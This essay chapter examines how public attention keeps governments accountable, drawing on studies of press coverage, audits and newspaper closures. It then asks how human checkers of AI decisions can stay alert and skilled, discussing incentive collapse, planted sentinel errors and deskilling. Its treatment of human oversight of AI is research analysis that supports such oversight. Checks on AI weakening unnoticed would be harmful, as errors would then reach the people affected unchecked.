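The British Post Office scandal shows how long this can take. Between 1999 and 2015, more than 900 people who ran local post offices were convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting, largely because a faulty computer system called Horizon had recorded money as missing. The Post Office told many of those who complained that nobody else was having trouble, so they did not know that others had the same problem. *Computer Weekly* published several of their stories in 2009, and a group of them won in the High Court in 2019. Most of the public paid little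 attention until January 2024, when ITV broadcast a drama about the case. Within ten days the government had promised a law to overturn the convictions.

The alarm eventually worked, but only because the victims had suffered badly enough to keep complaining for more than a decade. Smaller harms would give people less reason to persist. A claimant who is refused benefits at least knows it, but if the software paid a million people $3 too little, or never told some of them about a payment they could claim, probably nobody would complain. A police patrol, such as an auditor checking a sample of cases, could reveal such an error.

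Automation also removes some of the people best placed to notice and report problems. A caseworker who handles hundreds of claims can spot a pattern that no single claimant could see, and a union can collect similar reports from other offices.

### Public concern about AI in 2026

Polling from 2026 suggests that Americans care how AI develops. In a late-September survey of 2,140 adults for AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both Democrats and Republicans, and 8% said too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten of the adults surveyed also said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

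Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published the same month, found that 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. It also found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted those companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. The concern is not a brief reaction to one event. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% had already said in February that AI was advancing too quickly.

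With this much concern, people would probably listen to an alarm about AI. But they can worry about AI in general without scrutinizing any particular system. Telling an interviewer that AI needs safety standards takes a few seconds and requires no knowledge of what the standards contain. The effort of paying attention, *C*, is close to zero in a poll, so the answers are weak evidence of what people would do when it was higher.

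Concerned voters also disagree about who should act. In a Fox News poll, eight in ten wanted a careful approach to AI, but 28% thought the technology industry should oversee it, 26% preferred state governments and 24% preferred Congress. AP-NORC found that 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, while those who named a party split almost evenly. A politician has little to fear from worried voters who see no better alternative, although a party that won their trust on AI could gain a lot of votes.

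People seem to pay closer attention when AI affects them directly. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres became a prominent issue in major races before the midterm elections. Data centres affect particular neighbourhoods, like the housing plans that drew residents to meetings around Boston.

People also worry about AI today because it could take their jobs. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his greatest worry about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own, and that he could imagine self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. That gives him a strong personal reason to follow what the government does about AI. Once the trucks drove themselves, he would no longer have a job to protect, and if a dividend replaced his wage and arrived on time, he might have no equally pressing reason to keep watching.

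## Does accountability weaken when fewer people are watching?

A government might do its job just as well if people like Theusch stopped watching it. Countries where the press covers politics actively tend to be better governed, but that doesn't prove that attention improves government. Corrupt governments have more reason to silence the press, and bad government can make people lose interest in politics. The most useful studies look at places where scrutiny rose or fell for reasons unrelated to how well they were governed, such as a lottery that chose which towns to audit.

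These studies suggest that officials perform somewhat worse when the local press stops covering them. But giving voters information often has no effect on how they vote. In an Indonesian experiment, government auditors did much more than villagers to keep public money from going missing.

### Politicians whom newspapers ignore

An American newspaper writes more about a member of Congress if more of its readers live in that member's district. In northwestern Missouri, 93% of the *St. Joseph News-Press*'s readers lived in one district, so the paper had good reason to cover the district's representative. People in the south of the same district read the *Kansas City Star*, which had only 18% of its readers there. They had the same representative but probably saw far less news about what that person did.

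Snyder and Strömberg's *Press Coverage and Political Accountability* (a 2008 working paper, published in a journal in 2010) scores how well newspaper markets fit districts, from 0 for no fit to 1 for a perfect fit. The fit is largely accidental, because newspapers sell mainly around cities, while district boundaries depend on population counts and politics. The working paper estimates the effects of a rise from 0 to 1.

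| Outcome | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Newspaper articles about the representative | About 50% more |
| Voters who can name a candidate | About 30 percentage points more |
| Representative's appearances as a witness at hearings | 46% more |
| Gap between Democrats' and Republicans' voting records | 25% smaller |
| Federal spending per person | 10% more |
| Turnout in House elections | 0.8 percentage points higher |

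Most districts differ much less than this. The score's standard deviation, a measure of how much districts typically vary, was 0.24, so an ordinary difference in fit would have about a quarter of these effects.

Voters in well-covered areas were no better than others at naming a senator or saying which party controlled the House, so they don't seem to have been more interested in politics generally. Their knowledge of the local representative also changed when new boundaries moved their county into a district that got more or less coverage in its newspapers. The spending result is weaker. When Snyder and Strömberg compared the same county before and after a boundary change, the increase fell to 3–5% and met only a loose standard of statistical significance.

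These results show that politicians do more for their districts when the press covers them, which isn't quite the same as governing better. Jack Brooks, a Texas congressman, testified at hearings 14 times in 1994, including eight times before the committee that allocates federal money. The *Houston Chronicle* still asked, "If Brooks is so powerful, where's the pork?" When a well-covered district gets more federal money, taxpayers in other districts help pay for it.

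State legislatures get much less attention than Congress, so they are a better guide to what happens when few people are watching. *Press Coverage and Accountability in State Legislatures* (Myers, 2025) applied the same method to them for 2000 to 2022. Only 10% of people in a 2018 survey could name their state legislator. Where the fit between newspaper markets and legislative districts was one standard deviation better, about 13% could. Legislators there also missed 3.0% of votes instead of 3.3%, and each sponsored about two more bills. These differences are small, and more bills don't necessarily mean better laws. But legislators did respond to coverage, even though most of the people they represented still couldn't name them.

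Both studies also found that press coverage slightly increased sitting politicians' advantage in elections. Voters may be rewarding better work, or they may just recognise the name.

### When a local newspaper closes

American towns and counties borrow by selling bonds, and lenders charge more interest when they think a government may waste the money. Gao, Lee and Murphy (2020), in *Financing dies in darkness?*, studied borrowing costs in 204 counties that lost a daily newspaper between 1996 and 2015. From three years after the closure, the interest rate on new bonds was 0.055 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. The rise was 0.106 points for bonds that a town repays from the income of a particular project, which officials can misuse more easily.

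An extra tenth of a percentage point in interest adds about $650,000 to the cost of a typical $65 million bond issue over ten years. The average rise after a closure would cost about $360,000. The campaign group Rebuild Local News applied estimates from the study to areas across the country that lack local news, so the total in *Local News Shortage Leads to $1.1 Billion in Extra Borrowing Costs* is a projection rather than a new measurement.

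A declining local economy could both close a newspaper and worry lenders, so Gao and colleagues looked for ways to separate the effect of the closure from that of the economy. They compared each county with a neighbour of similar population that had its own newspaper, and found that interest rates differed by 0.073 percentage points. They also used the spread of Craigslist, a website that took classified advertising away from newspapers. Its arrival made a closure about 10 percentage points more likely, for reasons that had little to do with the county's finances, and the closures it caused raised interest rates by 0.04 to 0.06 percentage points.

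After a closure, counties also had about four more government employees per 1,000 residents, and their deficits were about $53 per person higher. Extra staff might provide better services, so these figures alone don't prove waste. Lenders' poorer information may also explain part of the higher interest, since the prices they paid for the same bond varied more after the paper closed.

Closures had more than twice the effect in states whose capitals are far from their economic centres, a distance that earlier research associates with worse government. Greater internet use did not significantly reduce the effect. People in those places could go online, but few websites had reporters covering the county budget.

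These newspaper studies are only indirect evidence of what happens when people lose interest in reading about their government. They measure the effects of having less to read about it, whereas abundance might leave people with plenty to read and no wish to read it. The two problems are connected, because a newspaper that nobody wants will eventually close.

### Brazil's published audits

In 2003, Brazil's federal government began auditing how towns chosen by lottery had spent federal money. The press and political parties could watch the draw. Between 10 and 15 auditors then spent about ten days in each town, checking accounts, inspecting building work and hearing residents' complaints. The government sent their findings to prosecutors and the town's legislature, and it posted a summary online and gave it to the media.

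Ferraz and Finan, in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), used the lottery to see how voters responded. They studied 373 towns whose mayors could run for a second term in October 2004. Auditors had reported on some of these towns before the election and on the others afterwards. On average, an audit before the election made no significant difference to whether the mayor won.

The effect depended on what the auditors had found. A report of two violations linked to corruption cut the mayor's chance of re-election by 7 percentage points, and a report of three cut it by almost 14. In towns with one local radio station, a report of two violations cut the chance by 11 points. When auditors found no corruption in a town with local radio, the mayor's chance rose by 17 points.

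Voters seem to have assumed that their mayor was somewhat corrupt and changed their votes only when the report was worse or better than they expected. These results are less secure than the overall one because the lottery randomized only when auditors arrived, not how corrupt a mayor was or whether the town had a radio station. They did hold up when Ferraz and Finan allowed for differences in education, population and political competition.

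Opponents also helped spread the news. In the small city of Viçosa, the mayor lost by 200 votes after the challenger publicised the auditors' report with pamphlets and a large screen in the city centre.

### Leaflets that changed no votes

Just giving voters similar facts seems to do much less. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) combined six trials in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Mexico and Uganda, part of a project called Metaketa I. Practical problems stopped a seventh trial in India. In the two months before an election, researchers used leaflets, text messages or videos to tell randomly chosen people how their politicians had performed, such as how often they took part in parliament or whether a town had misspent money. The researchers later asked people how they had voted.

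Across the trials' 24,007 observations, good news about a politician raised support by 0.62 percentage points, and bad news raised it by 0.36 points. The researchers had expected bad news to lower support. Neither effect was statistically distinguishable from zero.

This is strong evidence about ordinary information campaigns, because the teams fixed their main analysis before they saw the data and promised to publish whatever they found. The promise matters because researchers are more likely to publish a single trial if it succeeds. Together, the six trials had a good chance of detecting a change in about 5 votes in 100, but they could have missed a smaller effect.

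The information was new to most people, whose beliefs about their politicians were almost unrelated to the official records. Yet it did not change their opinion of how honest or hard-working those politicians were. People in some of the trials may not have understood the information well.

### Auditors and villagers in Java

Villagers who use a road have good reason to care whether officials steal the money for it. In 2003 and 2004, 608 villages in Java were about to surface dirt roads with grants, typically worth about $8,800, from a national programme. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, used these projects to compare checks by government auditors with checks by the villagers.

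Before building began, some randomly chosen villages learned that the central government's audit agency was certain to inspect their project, up from the usual chance of about 4%. Other villages sent out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where project officials had to explain their spending, and some of these villages also gave out anonymous comment forms.

Olken's engineers later dug samples from each road to estimate how much material the builders had used. They also checked local prices and wages, then compared the estimated cost with what officials had reported. On average, about 24% of the reported spending was missing. The certainty of an audit reduced missing spending by about 8 percentage points. The invitations and comment forms reduced it by much less, and those reductions were not statistically significant.

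The invitations raised attendance at the meetings by about 40%. But the meetings usually drew only 30 to 50 of about 2,500 adults, so the increase was perhaps 12 to 20 people, and most of the usual audience belonged to the village elite.

Villagers monitored more effectively when their own money was at stake. The invitations substantially reduced missing wages, because workers knew what they had received and wanted the rest. The invitations had no effect on missing materials, which made up most of the spending. If a supplier delivered too little gravel, each villager lost only a little and had little reason to complain. The comment forms worked only when schools distributed them, because village leaders otherwise tended to give them to their supporters.

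Auditing had limits as well. Almost 20% of spending was still missing in villages that knew an audit was coming, and officials there gave more project jobs to their relatives. The auditors mostly found faulty procedure, which was not enough to prove a crime.

### Why the results differ

Information has to reach people in a form they notice. The American newspapers covered their representatives for years, and in Brazil radio presenters and rival candidates repeated the auditors' findings to whole towns. Most people in the Metaketa trials received a message privately and could not know whether their neighbours had seen it. Three of the trials also presented the information in public. Bad news still had no effect there, but good news had a large one, although one trial accounted for most of it.

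The information must also change what people think. A Brazilian voter who expected one violation learned something important from a report of three, but might not have reacted to a report of one. The Metaketa voters learned new facts but did not change their opinion of the politician. Someone who hears that a deputy speaks less in parliament than others may not consider that a serious failing.

People also need some way to act. Javanese workers could demand their missing wages at a meeting that had to approve the accounts before the project received its next payment. A voter has only one vote, but a small shift in votes can defeat a mayor in a close race. This reduces the conflict between the Brazilian study and the Metaketa trials, because the study measured whether mayors won and the trials measured how individuals voted. A change of 3 votes in 100 could decide many close elections and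 still be too small for the trials to detect.

Officials may also behave better because they expect someone to expose them. The newspaper studies and Olken's experiment could detect this effect because they measured what officials did. The Metaketa trials instead measured how voters reacted to things politicians had already done. They give good reason to doubt that a leaflet before an election will make voters hold politicians to account, but they don't show that politicians would behave the same if nobody ever reported on them.

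### Can auditors replace the public?

Olken's results suggest that auditors can do much of the public's work of monitoring officials, and later evidence from Brazil supports this. According to Varella (2020), in *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?*, Eric Avis, Ferraz and Finan studied 2,241 audits in 1,949 towns for *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*. They found that a past audit reduced later corruption by about 8%, and attributed most of the reduction to officials' fear of penalties other than losing an election, such as prosecution.

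But the auditors in both countries relied on other people. In Java, they read their findings aloud at an open village meeting, where officials risked public shame even though prosecutions were rare. In Brazil, they talked to residents about what had gone wrong. If nobody came to the meeting or complained to the auditors, the audits would probably find less and frighten officials less.

Professional auditors may also lead the public to stop watching. *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020), a working paper that reanalyses Olken's experiment, found that the invitations and comment forms did greatly reduce missing spending in villages where no extra audit was due, but had no effect in villages that expected one. Villagers may have left the job to the auditors, or the auditors may already have prevented the thefts that villagers could have stopped. Because this result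 comes from comparing subgroups within an existing experiment, it needs a new trial to confirm it.

If villagers did leave the checking to auditors, a government that funded excellent auditors under abundance could unintentionally make its citizens less watchful. That would matter little while the auditors did their work, but it would be a serious problem if a later government cut their budget after people had lost the habit of checking for themselves.

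### How few watchers are enough?

A few watchers can be enough to find wrongdoing, and their independence and access to records seem to matter more than their number. Fifteen auditors could examine a Brazilian town's accounts in ten days, and they were trained, well paid and independent of the mayor. The 30 to 50 people at a Javanese village meeting had less skill, and many had ties to the officials they were supposed to question.

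Losing the only watcher may also weaken accountability much more than losing one of five. Gao and colleagues found that a newspaper closure raised interest rates by 0.103 percentage points in counties with few newspapers, where it usually left one or none. Closures had no significant effect in counties with many newspapers.

None of these studies gives a minimum number of watchers, partly because the people who find a problem need others who will react to it. A prosecutor can act on an auditor's report without public support, but a mayor who controls the prosecutor has little to fear unless voters care. Myers's results suggest that this audience can be small, since legislators responded to coverage that raised the share of people who knew their names by only a few percentage points. The legislators may have worried about party activists, donors or future opponents who read the same articles.

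### Who would send the auditors?

The audits in the Brazilian towns and Javanese villages could go ahead even if residents were indifferent, as long as someone above the local officials wanted to know where the money had gone. In Brazil, a newly elected national government started the programme to discourage the misuse of public money. In Indonesia, the central government's agency carried out the audits, and a World Bank loan funded the road programme.

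Even with nobody above it, a national government may send auditors to check lower officials, because it wants to stop them from stealing its money. It has much less reason to pay for a thorough audit of its own ministers. Opposition parties have a reason to demand one only if they think the findings would win them votes.

Lenders could also hold a government to account, even if voters take no interest. The rise in interest rates after newspapers closed shows that lenders charge for the risk of bad government. A finance minister who wants cheap loans therefore has a reason to publish honest accounts. Constant saw that governments' need for credit gives lenders this leverage. But a state that received huge revenues from AI might not need to borrow, and then its lenders, like its taxpayers, could lose their leverage.

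The law could make audits automatic, with a fixed budget and a public lottery like Brazil's. That would protect them through a few years of public indifference. But a government can change a law or appoint timid auditors, and it can do so most easily when nobody objects. (Even a secure audit office depends on its staff having reasons of their own to look hard.)

### Slow erosion and permanent loss

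As accountability slowly erodes, government gets worse, but people can still fix it if they start paying attention again. The loss becomes permanent if, by the time people object, they no longer have the means to change anything. Their rulers may have ended free elections, taken control of the courts, or replaced the staff who might have refused an unlawful order.

Accountability eroded slowly in Bell, a Californian city of about 37,000 people. Its local newspaper closed in the late 1990s. By 2010 the town manager was earning $787,637 a year, up from $72,000 in 1993, while the typical household earned about $30,000. Gao and colleagues quote a local activist who said residents had tried and failed to interest the media. Then reporters from the *Los Angeles Times* investigated, and two months later the county's district attorney charged eight officials, alleging they had stolen $5.5 million.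 A local paper might not have prevented this, but Bell could recover because a larger newspaper and a prosecutor outside the city were still doing their jobs.

The studies can detect erosion like Bell's only when it affects some places more than others. Gao and colleagues compared counties that had lost a newspaper with counties that had not. If scrutiny fell everywhere at once, as it might under abundance, both groups would worsen together and the comparison would show little or nothing. Most of the studies also cover short periods. Olken followed a single road project in each village, and Ferraz and Finan followed mayors through one election.

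These studies could not have detected a permanent loss of accountability, because all the countries kept holding elections and the local officials still had a national or state government above them. When a whole country loses the power to remove its rulers, researchers have no identical country to compare it with. The suspension of Kuwait's parliament is closer to this kind of loss than anything that happened in Bell, but it was not a change in public attention. The mostly modest effects in these studies are therefore little evidence about the risk of a loss that people could not reverse.

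Accountability that weakens slowly could also be lost permanently. Suppose the benefits office closes part of its appeals unit each year because fewer people complain. Each cut does little harm, and for a long time a new minister could reverse it. Eventually nobody is left who knows how to reopen an old case, and the office has deleted the records that would show which refusals were wrong.

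## Why would experts keep checking an AI that is almost always right?

Even a well-funded audit office needs auditors who check each case carefully, which becomes harder to ensure as the software improves. An auditor who has reviewed 900 correct decisions in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be correct, and she can finish sooner if she assumes it is. Her employer can pay her to keep checking, but the cost depends heavily on what the employer rewards. In the long run, the office also needs young people to learn the job, even though a machine already does it better than they will be able to for years.

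### Why paying for accuracy stops working

The rarer an AI's errors become, the more an employer must pay people to keep looking for them. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a rational employer might respond by delaying adoption of the better AI, letting the AI work alone and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people alert.

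Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove more general versions of the result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. In their model, an AI gets a case wrong with probability *p*. A checker chooses her effort *e*, from 0 (approving whatever the AI produced) to 1. Effort places a burden *c*(*e*) on her and gives her a chance *q*(*e*) of correcting any error the AI has made. A wrong answer therefore gets through with probability *p*(1 − *q*(*e*)). The employer can find out whether her answers are right but not how much effort she made.

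Suppose that her chance of catching an error equals her effort, that effort costs her *e*²/2, and that she earns a reward *R* for each correct answer. Her expected gain from a case is

*R*(1 − *p*(1 − *e*)) − *e*²/2

Extra effort raises her expected reward at the rate *Rp* and her cost at the rate *e*, so she increases her effort until *e* = *Rp*. To get half effort, an employer has to offer *R* = 0.5/*p*.

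| AI's error rate | Reward per correct answer | Expected pay with half effort | Expected pay with no effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 4.75 | 4.50 |
| 1% | 50 | 49.75 | 49.50 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 499.75 | 499.50 |

Half effort always earns the checker 0.25 more than no effort and costs her 0.125, so she gains by making it. The employer's bill grows because the employer also pays her for every answer the AI got right without her. At an error rate of 0.1%, she could approve everything unread and still collect 499.50 per case.

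Yin and colleagues call this incentive collapse. They prove that if pay rises linearly with accuracy and the checker doesn't mind risk, expected pay has to grow at least in proportion to 1/*p*. More elaborate schemes, such as bonuses for reaching a target or agreeing with other checkers, don't solve the problem. Under any rule based only on accuracy, the pay needed still grows without limit as errors become rarer, though the minimum they prove for this general case rises only with the logarithm of 1/*p*. Random spot checks fail too, because a case picked at random is no more likely to contain an AI error than any other.

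The general result appears to hold only when each payment depends on a fixed number of cases. An employer could instead use larger batches as errors became rarer, and pay only for a flawless batch. With the numbers above and an error rate of 0.1%, a prize of about 824 for 1,000 flawless cases would also produce half effort, at an average cost of about 0.50 per case. (This calculation is not from the paper.) But the employer would have to know the right answer to all 1,000 cases, and would then have little need for a checker.

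The same problem arises in finance. In Colliard and Zhao's model (*Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, 2025), better AI makes an investment more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, so the employer has to pay the worker more not to shirk.

### Planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. In a small share *ρ* of cases, called sentinel tasks, the employer knows the right answer but shows the checker a wrong one from the AI. She earns a bonus *b* if she corrects it. She can't tell sentinel tasks from ordinary cases without checking, so she has to put the same effort into all of them.

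In the simple example she now chooses *e* = *ρb*. If 5% of cases are sentinel tasks (*ρ* = 0.05) and the bonus *b* is 10, she again makes half effort. She catches half of the planted errors, so her expected bonus is 0.05 × 10 × 0.5, or 0.25 per case, whatever the AI's own error rate. The same extra 0.25 motivated her before, but then she could also have collected hundreds for approving everything.

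An employer can make a sentinel task by altering a correct answer, which is easy to do in large numbers but may produce mistakes that no AI would make. It can also reuse real mistakes that people caught earlier, which are more convincing but limited in supply. For example, a supervisor at the benefits office might give an auditor a claim from last year in which the software counted someone's income twice. Both methods need someone who already knows what the error looks like, so an auditor who earns her bonuses this way may become very good at finding known kinds of mistakes without getting better at noticing new ones.

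Yin and colleagues' method cut the cost of reaching a given statistical precision by about 80% in a test on survey data and 70% in a test on protein data. But they assumed that checkers would respond to pay as the model predicts, so the tests don't show how real people would behave.

Airports have much more practical experience with planted errors. Software called threat image projection adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, then tells the screener that it was a test. Without these pictures, most screeners would never see a bomb in a bag.

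People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, even if their pay stays the same. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures resembling X-rayed bags. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Planted errors may therefore help even without a bonus, because they make errors more common.

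Pictures added to X-rays only help with the task they are part of, however, so they give a screener no practice at searching people by hand. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers had got mock explosives or banned weapons past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. In one attempt, a screener patted down a tester and missed a fake bomb taped to his back.

### Checkers who already have an income

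Under abundance, a checker might have a comfortable income that she did not work for, and a bonus of 10 might no longer interest her. Yin and colleagues do not consider this, so the following extension of their model is only an illustration. Suppose she has an unearned income *y* and values money logarithmically, which means that a 1% rise in income is worth the same to her whether she is rich or poor. A bonus *b* is then worth ln(1 + *b*/*y*) to her. She chooses *e* = *ρ* ln(1 + *b*/*y*), so the bonus needed for a given effort is

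*b* = *y*(exp(*e*/*ρ*) − 1)

The bonus rises in proportion to *y*. If $200 per planted error is enough for someone with a dividend of $20,000 a year, someone with $100,000 needs $1,000. Only this proportion is informative, because the size of the bonus depends on how the model measures effort. (Half effort and a sentinel rate of 5% would give an absurd bonus of about 22,000 times *y*.)

This is a much milder problem than incentive collapse. A society that could pay everyone five times as much could probably pay its auditors five times as much too, and checking would take the same share of its wealth. But the bonuses would lose their effect if dividends grew every year while the audit office's pay scales stayed the same.

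### Keeping people in charge

An employer can also keep people attentive by giving them the final say. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models the choice between letting a worker or an AI decide. The AI either finds the best decision for the employer or finds nothing. The worker can study the case herself, but she and her employer may prefer different decisions. She studies the case less if the AI has the final say, because her work then matters only when the AI finds nothing. If she has the final say, her work matters every time, although she can still fall back on a good AI.

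For example, suppose the worker's favourite decision is worth 90% as much to the employer as the employer's own favourite, and the employer's favourite is worth half as much to the worker as hers. The worker's effort, *e*, is her chance of working out the case herself, and it reduces her payoff by *e*²/2, as before.

| How often the AI finds the best decision | Who has the final say | Worker's effort | Value to the employer (best possible = 1) |
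|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Worker | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 50% | AI | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 95% | Worker | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| 95% | AI | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The employer does better to let the worker decide when the AI is weaker, even though she sometimes chooses what suits her. With the stronger AI, the employer gets a better result by letting the AI decide, and the worker almost stops working.

Athey and colleagues also find that an employer may prefer a worse AI. In the same example, if the AI has the final say, raising its success rate from 20% to 40% lowers the value to the employer from 0.78 to 0.72, because the worker's effort drops from 0.8 to 0.6. An employer could also choose an AI whose decisions the worker dislikes. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (2020) gives the example of a biased hiring manager who reads every application because an unbiased AI might otherwise choose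 people he wouldn't.

The model is less useful as a guide to oversight than to running a company, because it assumes everyone knows how good the AI is. The worker in the last row of the table studies one case in twenty, so she would probably be slow to notice if the AI got worse or somebody tampered with it. The employer also has to want her to pay attention. A government that would rather avoid scrutiny has no reason to use a worse AI to keep its staff alert.

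### Recruiters with good and bad AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether better AI makes people careless. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and pick out the applicants who were good at mathematics. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so he knew the right answers. The recruiters charged about $40 an hour on average and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

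Some recruiters worked without AI, while others received advice from an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. Those with an AI knew which one they had and practised with it on eight applications before the 32 that counted. Dell'Acqua reports that recruiters with the 85% AI spent less time on each application, accepted its advice more readily and were less accurate than those with the 75% AI. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference.

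The difference in accuracy was small. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the paper's results that recruiters made the right choice 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the stronger one. The two AI groups differed more clearly on a score that also counted how confident the recruiters were, but that difference was barely statistically significant, and Collins doubts it would replicate. The instructions also described one AI as having performed "well" and the other "very well", so the wording may have influenced the recruiters more than the AIs' actual quality.

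Collins also points out that the better AI alone would have been right 85% of the time. Recruiters who used it scored more than ten points lower, so they must have overruled it often, and more often wrongly than rightly. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*) also found that people made less effort when the AI was confident, yet gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own judgment. Making checkers more active would therefore not be enough, since they also need to know when the AI is likely to be wrong.

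Neither experiment reproduces the conditions that worry Bastani and Cachon most. A recruiter checking an AI that is wrong in 15% of cases has something to correct every few minutes, whereas an auditor checking a much better system might work for days without finding an error.

### Where new checkers would come from

A bonus for catching errors is useless if the checker can't recognise one. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that automation will cut off the supply of people who can. Experts usually begin by doing routine work under someone more experienced, and this is the work that firms automate first. Catalini and colleagues call the result the "missing junior loop". They represent the growth of skill with an equation that, in words, is

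change in skill = *δ* × study^*γ* × (work + *σ* × simulation)^(1 − *γ*) − *d* × skill

*δ* is how fast people learn, *γ* is how much the job depends on theory, *σ* is how realistic simulated practice is, from 0 to 1, and *d* is how fast skill fades. The equation multiplies study by practice, so study without any practice adds nothing. Suppose theory and practice matter equally, and a trainee spends 16 hours a week on each. If she spends her practice hours on a simulator that is a quarter as good as real work, she learns half as fast.

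The equation is an assumption, and Catalini and colleagues do not estimate its values for any profession. They cite research showing that demand for entry-level workers has fallen in jobs exposed to AI. That decline fits their argument but could have other causes. They also describe a "codifier's curse", in which an expert's corrections to an AI can become training data for the AI that replaces her. She could refuse to help, but her employer would probably find someone else to do it.

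Catalini and colleagues see simulated practice as the main remedy, and they expect AI to make it much better than ordinary training. A trainee auditor could work through thousands of invented claims, with errors far more common than in real life. In a world of abundance, she would have plenty of time for it. But apprentices used to earn money while they learned, and a trainee practicing in a simulator earns nothing unless somebody pays her to do it.

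People who already have the skill can lose it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on automation and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who supervise AI agents have to approve one step after another and gradually stop reading what they approve. Experienced programmers begin to assume that code is correct because it passes automatic tests. The paper connects this to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to take over.

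The best-known medical example is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń and colleagues, which studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced an AI to point out growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it in the three months after. The study was observational, so the two groups of patients may have differed. The clinics were also busier in the second period, so the doctors may have been more hurried. Still, a fall of 6 percentage points within months, among doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, suggests that skill can fade quickly.

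Experts who lose skill gradually could stop checking suddenly. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a model in which tiny differences in how well people can verify an AI's work lead to very different behaviour. One worker finds it worthwhile to check, while another who is barely less able leaves the task to the AI. An auditor whose skill was slowly fading might therefore check almost as much as ever until her skill fell below the level at which checking was worthwhile, and then stop.

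Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating the people who supervise AI, training them to notice when they are tired, and adding pauses that make them think before they approve something. Employers could also set aside days when staff work without AI. All of this takes time away from other work, so somebody has to value the skill enough to accept less output.

### Insuring human skill

Clients might pay a firm to preserve its staff's skill if they could tell it had. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) models a firm that promises its clients a fixed sum if an AI error gets past its staff. The promise costs less for a firm whose staff can still catch errors, so it can help clients tell that firm from one that only signs what the AI writes.

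The promise works like a fine for missing an error. Yin and colleagues leave fines out of their model because they assume pay never falls below zero. In the simple example, a checker who owed 500 for each error she let through would put in half effort at an error rate of 0.1%, and owe only 0.25 per case on average. Fines avoid incentive collapse because she pays only when she misses an error. But she must have 500 to lose, and a firm that promises $10 million needs that much money or an insurer that will pay it.

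An insurer that doesn't inspect firms charges skilled and unskilled ones the same price, so its backing doesn't help clients tell them apart. Bauer calculates how much of the money behind a firm's promise does help. If a firm has $1 million of its own and an insurer provides up to $9 million more at a fair price, only the firm's $1 million helps when the insurer never audits. The figure rises to $5.5 million if audits reveal the firm's true skill half the time, and to $10 million if they always do. The insurer could examine training records, staff rosters and drills in which staff handle AI failures.

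This is a theoretical result, and insurers are still deciding how to treat AI. Bauer notes that special policies for AI liability appeared in 2025 and 2026, and that some general liability policies began excluding generative AI in January 2026. The result also depends on clients being able to choose between firms. People who claim housing benefit can't take their claims to a better office, so a government would need another reason to preserve its auditors' skill.

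### Young mathematicians

Mathematics gives an early indication of whether people will still train for work that AI can do. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a September and early October 2026 survey of 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from nearly 60 institutions. AI had recently solved several well-known problems in their field. About 70% said that, over the previous couple of months, they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics.

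The survey's charts, as reported in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026), also show that only 9% thought they had become more likely to stay. About 77% felt less motivated to do research because of AI, while 10% felt more so, and 76% expected it to be harder to get a permanent academic job.

Brandenberger and colleagues warn that the survey is not rigorous. They distributed it through departments, colleagues and group chats, and people who were worried may have been more likely to answer. Respondents who said they were less likely to stay have not necessarily decided to leave. Almost everyone answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 further solutions to open problems, so opinions may have changed since.

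Worries about jobs would matter less under abundance, because nobody would need an academic salary. Losing motivation is more troubling because it may have little to do with money. One respondent found it hard to do research or attend seminars when "none of the individual work will matter much in the future". Another said they enjoyed the "maximum AI" version of mathematics less than the work they were used to and might prefer to leave.

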